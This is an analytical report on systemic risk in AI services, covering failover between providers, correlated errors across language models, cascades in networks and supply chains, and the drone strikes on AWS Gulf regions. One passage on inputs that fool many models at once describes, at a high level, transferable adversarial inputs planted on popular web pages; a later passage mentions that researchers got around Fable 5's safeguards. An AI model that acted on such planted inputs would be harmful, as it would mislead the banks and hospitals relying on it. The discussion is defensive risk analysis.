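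The usual remedy is to wait longer after each failed attempt and to vary the wait at random, so that users' programs don't all retry at once. Slack also uses a circuit breaker, a program that diverts traffic to another model when a provider's errors or slow responses pass a limit. It still sends the failing provider a few requests and increases the number only as that provider recovers. This keeps Slack's traffic from overloading the provider, but other customers' traffic could still overload it if it returned suddenly.

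### Evidence that rivals became overloaded

Overload within a single company is well documented, as in OpenAI's routing error of 14 July 2026, but evidence that one provider's outage overloaded another is much weaker. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes an earlier occasion when ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity were down together. Perplexity reported that a surge in requests had put it over capacity, as one would expect if ChatGPT's users had moved there, but Claude's error message concerned a fault in displaying its website. During another ChatGPT outage, according to IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam*, searches for Claude nearly doubled and traffic to DeepSeek rose by 109%. Some users do switch, then, but these figures don't show how many, because traffic at a small service can double when only a small share of ChatGPT's users arrive. Mathrubhumi, an Indian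 news outlet, found no verified evidence that users leaving Claude had brought down ChatGPT in the overlapping outages of September 2026.

Users can also overload a provider by switching to it while its rival still works. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* reports an outage that followed a campaign to leave ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement with the US defence department, and says the new users may help explain the outage. Those users had been arriving for days, whereas a failure at a large rival could send more within minutes. ICTbusiness reports that complaints about Claude in early 2026 clustered around surges in demand and releases of new models. Providers seem to run short of capacity fairly often. A full cascade from one to another is a plausible risk, but nobody has clearly observed one.

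### What a second provider can and can't do

Failover can work well for an individual customer. Intercom's Fin uses several models and can reach most of them through more than one company. Anthropic's models, for example, are available from Anthropic, Amazon and Google. When OpenAI had an outage on 10 June 2025, Intercom moved Fin's traffic to Anthropic's models. Intercom promises customers that Fin will be available 99.8% of the time each month, which allows less than an hour and a half of downtime. A service that relied only on Claude's API would have missed that target in early 2026, when the API's availability was 99.05%, according to Uptime Institute.

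No public survey seems to have measured how many organisations could do the same. Trout and colleagues write that most application developers keep a second provider ready for immediate use, but they give no data or source for this. The studies of websites give some reason to doubt this. Using two DNS providers is much simpler than using two AI models, yet most of the 100,000 popular sites that Kashaf and colleagues measured depended on a single outside DNS provider. Developers of AI applications may be more careful, since model providers fail more often than DNS providers. But having accounts with two companies isn't enough if nobody has tested the instructions on the second model or reserved capacity for it.

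Slack's experience shows how much work it takes to add a second provider. Slack started in 2023 with models in several Amazon regions, then added substitutes that could take over when the preferred model slowed down or hit its limits. All of these ran on Amazon, so a failure of Amazon's whole AI service could have stopped them together. By early 2026, Slack had added Google's cloud, which required new security and legal reviews, software to translate between the two companies' error messages, a shared monitoring system, and engineers who understood both clouds. Slack says the change removed single points of failure, but gives no figure for outages avoided. It also reports better answers and faster responses because it can choose from more models.

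The benefit depends heavily on whether the two providers fail together. If each is down with probability $p$ and their failures have correlation $\rho$, both are down with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If each provider is down 1% of the time ($p$ = 1%), one provider alone is down for 88 hours a year. Two independent providers are both down 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. If their outages have a correlation of 0.1, both are down 0.109% of the time, or about nine and a half hours a year. That is eleven times as long as if they were independent, but the second provider still prevents nearly nine-tenths of the downtime of relying on one.

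Failover that doesn't always work has the same effect. If the two providers are independent but the switch fails one time in ten, the customer is again down 0.109% of the time. The formulas are identical, so a customer who looks only at total downtime can't tell a shared supplier from an unreliable switch. Bhatt adds that frequent outages currently keep Intercom's failover well tested. If providers become more reliable, companies will have to cause outages deliberately to check that their failover still works.

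A third provider helps with an unreliable switch but does little about a shared supplier. If the correlation of 0.1 comes entirely from one component that all the providers use, adding a third provider reduces the time when all are down only from 0.109% to 0.101%, because the shared component causes nearly all of that downtime. Bhatt warns of such "co-dependency" between the companies that serve the same model.

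Suppliers that seem independent can rely on the same source. *Structural Measures of Resilience for Supply Chains* (Papachristou, Rahimian and Azadegan, 2023) describes a 2012 explosion at a German factory of the chemical company Evonik, which stopped production of an ingredient for a plastic used in car fuel and brake lines. Carmakers could buy the plastic from more than one company, but the ingredient effectively came from a single source, and they warned that production could stop within weeks. Similarly, a customer that buys from two AI model providers may not know which chips, networks and data centres they share, and the backup model may also make the same mistakes as the first.

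Customers can also cause correlated failures. If most customers of one large provider have chosen the same backup, they can overload it by all switching to it when the provider fails. Each customer may have tested its own failover successfully, because one company's test adds almost nothing to the backup's load.

### When two networks need each other

Failures can also pass back and forth between systems that do different jobs. For instance, a power station may need a communication network to control it, while the network needs electricity.

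*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks with the same number of nodes, where each node is paired at random with one in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster of its own network. When some nodes in the first network fail, their partners in the second fail too. This cuts other nodes off from the second network's largest cluster, so their partners in the first network fail as well, and so on.

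For homogeneous networks, a short equation shows why this is dangerous. Let $k$ be the average number of links per node, $p$ the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and $P$ the share in the working cluster at the end. The chance that a node has at least one link into that cluster is $1-e^{-kP}$. In a single network, a node needs such a link once:

$$P = p\,(1-e^{-kP}).$$

In a pair of networks, the node and its partner each need one:

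$$P = p\,(1-e^{-kP})^2.$$

Suppose that nodes in two mutually dependent networks average four links in each network, and the working cluster has shrunk to 1% of the nodes. A surviving node has about a 4% chance of a link to the cluster in one network, but only about a 0.15% chance in both, so the cluster can't sustain itself and shrinks to nothing. A single network with four links per node breaks apart after losing 75% of its nodes at random, and its largest cluster shrinks gradually until then. The mutually dependent pair collapses at a loss of about 39%, when the working cluster drops abruptly from 31% of all nodes to none.

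Networks with unequal numbers of links per node usually resist random failure well, but they lose this advantage when they depend on each other. Buldyrev and colleagues showed that a large network with a power-law exponent of 3 or less can withstand the random loss of nearly all its nodes on its own, but two such networks that depend on each other cannot. Among interdependent networks that averaged four links per node, those with more unequal numbers of links were more vulnerable to random failure. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and the hub fails when that node gets cut off. More unequal networks also have more of these poorly connected nodes if the average number of links stays the same.

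This reverses the first half of the claim, since the feature that protects a single network from accidents makes a mutually dependent pair more vulnerable to them. But this result requires every node to depend on a partner, with no backup and no repair. The random pairing also matters, because hubs would be harder to cut off if they depended mainly on other hubs.

AI and its infrastructure don't yet depend on each other to that extent. AI services need clouds, but a cloud region can keep running without a language model. Clouds are more likely to depend on AI during repairs. OpenAI's incident of 23 July 2026 disrupted its coding tool, Codex, along with ChatGPT and its APIs. If the engineers repairing the faulty network had needed Codex, the fault would have left them without it. In the large outages of 2025, engineers still repaired the systems themselves.

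In Shelby's terms, such tools are degradable as long as enough engineers can work without them. If companies cut those engineers, or if AI-written systems become too large for people to understand quickly, repairs will depend more on AI. Suppose engineers lose the tools in one outage in ten, and repairs then take three times as long. Average downtime would rise by 20%, and the longest outages would become much longer.

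A looser dependence already exists in software development. Developers of AI services store much of their code on GitHub, and AI coding agents use it heavily. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, reports that GitHub's availability fell to about 90% over a month, according to an unofficial status page, partly because it couldn't handle the extra traffic from those agents. During outages, models already running would have kept working, but developers might have had to wait to fix or update them.

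### How ordinary failures reach hubs

Even one-way dependence can carry an accident to a hub. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (Rolf, Inoue and Lang, 2026) simulates about 77,000 firms in the car industry with 197,000 links from suppliers to customers. When a supplier fails, each of its customers looks for another firm that makes a similar product. The new supplier can accept orders only up to its spare capacity, which averages 25% of its normal output. A customer that can't replace a lost product in time may fail too, and its own customers then start looking for another supplier.

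In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues picked between 1 and 100 firms at random to fail first. Only 8.8% of these were hubs, defined as the 10% of firms with the most links. But 94% of the firms that failed one step downstream were hubs. The reason, as in Cohen and colleagues' calculation, is that following a random link tends to lead to a well-connected node. A carmaker with 400 suppliers, for example, is much more likely to lose one than a workshop with two.

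An accident in a supply chain can start at an obscure firm and reach a hub through the parts the hub buys. OpenAI's incident of 23 July showed that large model providers are exposed in the same way, because they rely on many clouds, networks and software suppliers.

The simulated accidents were still fairly small. When up to five firms failed at random, the median number of further failures was three or fewer, although some groups of starting firms caused nearly 100 on average. With 100 starting firms, the median was 189. The failure of a single hub caused about 16 further failures on average, compared with about one or fewer for a firm with only one link, but 16 failures among more than 70,000 firms is far from a collapse. Rolf and colleagues chose these hubs at random from the best-connected 10%, so an attacker who knew which firm's failure would be most damaging could do more damage.

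A regional disaster did far more harm. In a scenario based on the 2011 earthquake in Japan, many suppliers in the affected area failed together. Each of the five main Japanese carmakers failed in at least 94% of the simulated runs, even though none was ever among the first firms to fail.

Firms that fail in the simulation never reopen, which exaggerates lasting damage. The database names the products on only 6% of the links, so Rolf and colleagues had to estimate the rest, and the results depend on those estimates. The database also covers carmakers' direct suppliers better than firms further up the supply chain, which exaggerates the role of hubs.

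The availability of substitutes mattered more than the customer's size or how heavily it relied on the failed supplier. Among customers that lost a product, 29.9% failed where it had the fewest alternative suppliers, compared with 4.4% where it had the most. Counting customers identified 18 of the 50 most damaging suppliers, while a measure that also included indirect customers and the availability of substitutes identified 32.

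The definition of a substitute had a large effect too. In one version, a customer could turn to any firm that shared a product with the failed supplier, even if that firm didn't make the part the customer had lost. When the substitute had to make a product similar to the lost one, cascades after a hub failure were four to five times larger, or 1.2 to 18 times larger under other plausible settings. A study of AI services could underestimate cascades in the same way if it treated every other language model as a substitute. The hospital's second model is a substitute only if it can write usable notes from the same recordings and the hospital has permission to send them there.

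## When different models make the same mistakes

A hospital whose transcription model goes down can switch to a second one, but the second model may transcribe the same drug name incorrectly. If most hospitals use one of these two models, many could file notes with the same error in the same week. Every service would be running normally, so nothing would trigger a switch to a backup.

Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones. Banks can create a monoculture by all buying from the same provider or, without knowing it, by buying from different providers whose models make the same mistakes. Most of the theory comes from hiring and lending, where researchers asked what happens when every firm ranks applicants with the same algorithm.

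### When a more accurate algorithm does worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even in ordinary conditions. The traditional worry, which comes from farming, is about unusual conditions, such as a disease that destroys a region planted with a single crop. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm either uses its own evaluator or buys a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but it is the same for every buyer. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

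In a simple example, there are three applicants and only one is any good. Every ranking puts the strong applicant either first or last. A firm's own evaluator puts them first 70% of the time and the vendor's algorithm does so 85% of the time. The firms' own evaluators make their mistakes independently. These are the chances of hiring the strong applicant:

| Firms that buy the algorithm | A firm that buys it | A firm that doesn't | Either firm |
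|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 45.5% | 91% |
| One | 55.25% | 40.25% | 95.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | – | 85% |

Buying the shared ranking raises a firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant from 45.5% to 55.25% if the other firm doesn't buy it, and from 40.25% to 42.5% if the other firm does. So both firms buy it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of the 45.5% it would have had if neither had bought. Both firms miss the strong applicant 15% of the time when they share a ranking, because one mistake decides both hires, but only 9% of the time when they use independent evaluators, because both evaluators have to be wrong.

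Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the same thing can happen with many kinds of ranking error, but under one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. The losses they calculate are small. With three firms and four applicants, the average value of a hire is 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another case, the total is about 4% lower with the shared algorithm.

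*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when firms choose freely among such rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable. This requires each ranking to be more likely to order any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. If rankings can violate that condition without limit, as a severe bias against one group might, the lost value is also unbounded.

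So monoculture may do little harm in ordinary conditions. The greater danger is that nearly every model will be wrong about the same thing at once. The likelihood of that depends on how often models from different suppliers make the same mistakes.

### How often models share mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using three sets of data. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and on Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042. For the third, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairings. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong.

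On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random picks would.

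Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company, were similar in size or had the same architecture. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also shared more mistakes. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often, while sharing a company added only 2.2. Customers who all choose the most accurate models are therefore choosing models that are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

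Models from different suppliers can give the same wrong answers. A Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A customer who bought both as a precaution would have received nearly the same answers from each.

They also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of that 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible ranking would place low.

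How often pairs of models fail together doesn't determine how often all of them do. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of questions, or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore counted joint failures directly, using 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such questions, a few errors in the answer key would change the result noticeably.

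Shared mistakes also weaken the common precaution of asking several models and taking the majority answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including many that the vote got wrong.

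A standard formula converts the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of $n$ models into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied nine models that graded the same items. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

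### Whether a different supplier helps

Many companies have one model check another's work. The check fails silently if both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability of this as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With equal error rates, this is the formula for two providers being down at once, with wrong answers in place of outages.

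Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%, so modestly better models can help more than a noticeably more diverse pair.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 downloadable models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A bank that picks a second model mainly because another company made it may therefore gain little.

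Other differences between models may be more useful for avoiding shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models the same open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compressed together, since answers built in similar ways take up less space when compressed as one file. Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, though the relationship was modest. Once the compression measure was held constant, differences in the answers' meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers. Panels of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels.

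A company can also catch some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, each model's answers are consistent and the test misses the mistake.

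### Whether the errors reach human judgement

A shared mistake does less harm if people notice it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for signs that AI errors had spread to human forecasts on Metaculus, a website where users estimate the probability of future events.

Spiro first gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones by the standard formula (Spiro gives 1.3). The correlation probably overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Two forecasters who gave every question a 30% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even if 30% was the best possible forecast each time.

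To test whether models influence people's forecasts, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth. After adjusting for the movement towards the truth, a gap of ten percentage points between the model and human forecasts was associated with a human shift of only 0.2 points towards the models. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, so it is weak evidence for or against such an influence.

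Metaculus users are also unusually hard to mislead. Their average squared error was about half that of the best model, so they had little reason to copy its forecasts. A tired doctor reviewing AI-written notes may defer to the AI much more.

Spiro also found that people and models tended to overestimate in the same subject areas on questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing. If this holds, a human reviewer might miss some of the same mistakes that a second model misses. The evidence is thin because it covers only five subject areas, and the resemblance disappeared in questions that closed after the launch.

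### How much agreement is too much

All these results compare the observed agreement with how much independent models would agree, and researchers have to choose that baseline. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan show that much of the apparent excess agreement can come from this choice. Garg and Raghavan had each co-written one of the earlier studies.

Differences in question difficulty alone can make models' mistakes look connected. Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones correctly, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each scores 70%, and on any given question, one model's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely.

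| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong | 5% | 55% | 30% |
| Both are wrong | 0.25% | 30.25% | 15.25% |

A researcher who knew only the overall scores would expect both models to be wrong on 9% of questions (30% of 30%). They are actually both wrong on 15.25%, which gives a correlation of 0.30 between their errors, in the range that Gorbett and colleagues found between real models.

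A tempting wrong answer can have a similar effect. If one of three wrong options accounts for three-quarters of all mistakes and the other two for an eighth each, two unconnected models that are both wrong will agree 59% of the time, almost the same as the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates a difficulty for each answer option. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models now agreed slightly less than expected. Some excess agreement remained on Hugging Face, where the models fell into two groups that seemed to reflect who had developed them rather than their accuracy or strongest subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

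Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a monoculture. The method has to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so if every model has learned the same false fact, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, those models appeared almost independent. The correlation appeared as they added other companies' models, some of which could answer questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

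For a bank or a hospital, the dispute affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the risk. In the example, both models are wrong on 15.25% of questions, whatever the reason. If a recording is too noisy to understand, a better microphone might help, but a third model won't. If the models share a gap in their training data, a model trained on other data could help. The excess over a baseline gives a clue about which case applies, but estimating losses requires the unadjusted rate at which the models are wrong together.

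### The defence of monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less harmful than critics suppose. Their main opponents say that a shared algorithm can shut a person out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Firms that share one still hire different people, because after one firm hires the top applicant, the next hires the runner-up.

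This reply doesn't apply to infrastructure. When a model wrongly blocks a payment at one bank, other banks don't become more likely to approve their own payments correctly. Hedden and Raghavan say that their analysis mostly covers fields like hiring, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

A weaker version of the reply still applies. As with outages in the loss model, sharing a supplier doesn't raise the average number of failures if the shared model is as reliable as the separate ones. It only makes the failures happen together. But if every bank wrongly blocks card payments on the same day, customers can't use another bank's card instead, so the same number of failures does more harm.

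Hedden and Raghavan also point out that firms could combine their algorithms into one. In their hiring simulations, firms that shared the average of many independent rankings chose better applicants than firms that each used their own. But real models share mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove those, as the majority vote on Colombian law illustrates. For infrastructure, the combined system would also be a new hub, and a fault in it would affect everyone. Shared mistakes do help the defence in another way, because customers lose little accuracy by all using one model if separate models would have been wrong about the same things anyway.

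In hiring, competition also limits the damage. A firm that screens applicants differently from its rivals can find good ones whom the shared algorithm missed. A bank has a similar incentive to detect fraud that gets past its rivals' models. A hospital gains much less from making different mistakes from nearby hospitals, although patients in the area would be safer. Competition therefore gives weaker protection where the benefits of variety go mostly to other people.

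Problems may be easier to find and fix when one algorithm makes all the decisions, and this is the point that carries over best. A provider that corrects a shared model corrects it for all its customers. This resembles the quick recovery from the outages of 2025, except that a wrong answer may go unnoticed. If every bank uses the same model, investigators also have no different model to compare it with.

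### Inputs that fool many models at once

Hedden and Raghavan discuss whether monoculture encourages applicants to game the system, since they need to study only one algorithm. In hiring, the number of jobs limits the damage, and an applicant who tricks the algorithm still takes only one. Fraud has no such limit, because a criminal who finds a payment pattern that a shared model misses can use it at every bank that relies on that model. If other providers' models miss the same pattern, it also works at the banks that use them.

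*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes the chance that all models fail on a random input from the chance that they all fail on one particular input. Accidents depend mostly on the first. An attacker can choose the input, so a very low average failure rate gives little protection if some inputs are nearly certain to make every model fail.

Models can fail on the same inputs because their shared training data has gaps. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that models can learn to assess only from examples, and all the models learn from the same 3,000 people. There is a 5% chance that none of those people belong to the group. In that case, every model may reject the group's qualified members. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold show that closing such a gap generally takes more data. Training more models on the same data can help only when the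 mistake comes from randomness in training.

Shared mistakes also make it easier to find inputs that every model gets wrong. If five models were each wrong on 10% of questions and their mistakes were independent, someone trying questions at random would need 100,000 attempts on average to find one that all five got wrong. At the rate in Chen's mathematics test, it would take about 19 attempts to find a question that all 67 models got wrong. Such questions would make up about 5% of those ordinary users ask, but an attacker who had found one could use it repeatedly.

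A criminal needs a model to give a particular wrong answer, such as approving a fraudulent payment, so a mathematics question that no model can solve is of little use. Security researchers have known for more than a decade that inputs designed to fool one image classifier often fool others, including some trained separately. They have since found that such attacks also transfer between language models, although success varies widely with the models and the task. The benchmark results can't show how well they would transfer today, because the benchmark questions weren't designed to cause errors.

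An attacker who takes down a model provider can stop at most the services that depend on it. But one with an input that works on several providers' models can target customers of all of them without breaking into any company. A second provider protects a hospital or bank against an outage, but much less against such an input.

To reach many customers, an attacker still has to send the crafted input to many institutions or put it somewhere that many models will read it, such as a popular web page, because each input normally affects only the request that contains it. A bank's other checks may stop a payment even if the model approves it, and models change often enough that an input may stop working. But each provider has to correct its own model, and none will know to do so until someone notices the wrong answers.

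## Deliberate removal of a provider or a cloud region

Iranian drones crippled two of Amazon's cloud regions in the spring of 2026, and in June a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Both acts deliberately cut off services, whereas an attacker who feeds crafted inputs to a model leaves its provider running.

### Drone strikes on two cloud regions

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which fired back at Israel and US allies in the Gulf. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* cites an Emirati military count of 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and more than 540 drones launched at the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a region with three availability zones in the UAE and another in Bahrain. Most of this timeline comes from AWS's public event log (2026).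 Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported the second disruption in Bahrain.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March, about 12:30 UTC | Objects hit a data centre in one UAE zone and start a fire, and the fire service cuts its power |
| 2 March, about 06:00 UTC | A second UAE zone and one Bahrain zone lose power |
| About 23 March | Nearby drone activity disrupts the Bahrain region again |
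| Early April | A second Bahrain zone fails and the whole region becomes unavailable |
| 30 April | AWS expects restoring both regions to take several months |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on recovering data held only in the first UAE zone or only in Bahrain |

AWS had designed its regions to survive what happened on the first day. Customers who ran their applications across several zones were unaffected, according to a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026). S3, Amazon's main storage service, kept working because it can survive the total loss of one zone. New servers became harder to get in the other two zones because customers leaving the damaged zone were requesting them at the same time. By the earlier formula, each of two surviving zones needs spare capacity equal to 50% of its normal load to take over from a third, and a single surviving zone would need 200% to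 take over from the other two.

The region was not designed to withstand the loss of a second zone. S3 and the DynamoDB database began to fail, and nobody could start a new server anywhere in the UAE region. Servers already running in the third zone stayed up, but some relied on services in the other two. The log lists disrupted AI services, including Bedrock, through which customers reach models from several companies, and SageMaker, which customers use to build and run their own. In Bahrain, it also lists Amazon Transcribe, which, like the hospital tool, turns speech into text.

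Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* reports that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank temporarily lost both its mobile app and its contact centre. The ride-hailing company Careem also went down but had fully restored its services by 3 March. Both damaged UAE zones were still out that day, so Careem must have been using the surviving zone or computers elsewhere.

After the second strike, the safest customers were those with working copies in another region. N2WS's *What the UAE AWS Outage Means for Every Regulated Entity* claims that these organisations recovered within minutes while others were down for 17 hours, though N2WS sells backup software and has an interest in that conclusion. Some customers may not have had this option. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) points out that data residency rules require many banks, hospitals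 and government agencies to keep data inside their own country, so they could not legally follow AWS's advice to move it to Europe. Christian doesn't name a customer that such a rule stopped.

Customers in AWS's Bahrain region had about a month between losing the first zone and losing the second, and AWS reports that most moved out in that time. Kong, which makes API gateways, was one supplier that stayed. According to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), the service its Middle East customers use to manage their gateways was producing errors on 23 March, but the gateways were still passing requests. By 2 April, Kong had no date for restoring the management service and was encouraging customers to move to another region. Because Kong had separated managing the gateways from carrying traffic, the failure of the management service didn't immediately stop the traffic.

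AWS first expected repairs to take at least a day. By mid-September the Bahrain region had been out for about 3,900 hours. By comparison, an outage of all 39 AWS regions as long as Google's June 2025 incident would total about 290 region-hours. Most customers lost service for much less time than the region was down, because they rebuilt their systems elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach. Those without a copy elsewhere lost their data permanently.

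The damage hardly spread beyond the Gulf. Christian describes the disruption as global as well as regional, but the AWS log barely supports this. It includes problems with a few worldwide services, such as Amazon's DNS service and content delivery network, but most are listed as less severe than those in the two damaged regions. Amazon has 39 regions (Fortune, 2026). If all were the same size, losing two would remove about 5% of Amazon's cloud, or 1.3% of the world market at Amazon's 26% share. The true figure is probably lower, because the Gulf regions are unlikely to be among the largest. $A(2)$ was therefore small for the world as a whole, although for a bank in Abu Dhabi, losing two zones could mean a total loss.

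The log lists drones as the cause of the damage but has no information about what Iran was aiming at. Direct hits on two of the three UAE zones, about 17 hours apart, suggest that someone chose them as targets, but they aren't proof, because hundreds of drones were in the air.

### Zone redundancy under attack

Suppose each of three zones is down with probability $p$ and a service needs two of them. If the zones fail independently, the service is down with probability

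$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

If each zone is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, a service spread across zones is down for about 95 seconds a year. This is a good argument for using several zones to protect against power cuts and fires.

If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that somebody attacks the region and disables two zones for six months, average downtime rises by 4.4 hours a year, about 170 times as much as the independent failures cause. The length of the repair matters as much as the chance of an attack. With a six-month repair, even an attack expected once in 167,000 years would add as much downtime as all the independent failures.

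Adding zones helps much less against an attacker than against accidents. If a service needs three of its five zones, independent failures take it down for about a third of a second a year, 300 times less than with three zones. But an attacker has to hit only one more site, three instead of two.

AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometres of each other so that they can exchange data quickly. The zones are far enough apart that a fire in one would not spread to the others, but the same missiles and drones could reach all of them. Stark and Wilkie (2026) argue in *Sovereign 2.0* that cloud customers often design for failures within a region but rarely for an unstable region that everyone is trying to leave at once.

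A customer's response should also depend on what caused the first failure. Moving to another zone is sensible after an ordinary power fault, because the other zones are about as safe as usual, but after a strike the next zone may be in danger too. On the afternoon of 1 March, AWS advised customers who needed immediate recovery to use an unaffected zone or another region. Those who picked the nearby zone that failed the next morning would have had to move twice.

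### Removal by legal order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on access to AI models unprecedented.

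The order didn't bar Americans, but Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's own tests found that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could identify the same software flaws.

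The Commerce Department selected Anthropic's products by name, and customers lost them as completely as they would have in an attack. This was not a targeted attack as defined earlier, because the department was not trying to harm those customers.

According to Claude's official notice, quoted by 9to5Mac, open Fable 5 sessions would end with an error, and new ones would run on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. Programs that requested Fable 5 through the API would also get an error, and developers had to switch them to another model. One developer's account, *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes moving automated work to Opus 4.8 without any project stalling. Replacing Mythos 5 was harder, because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

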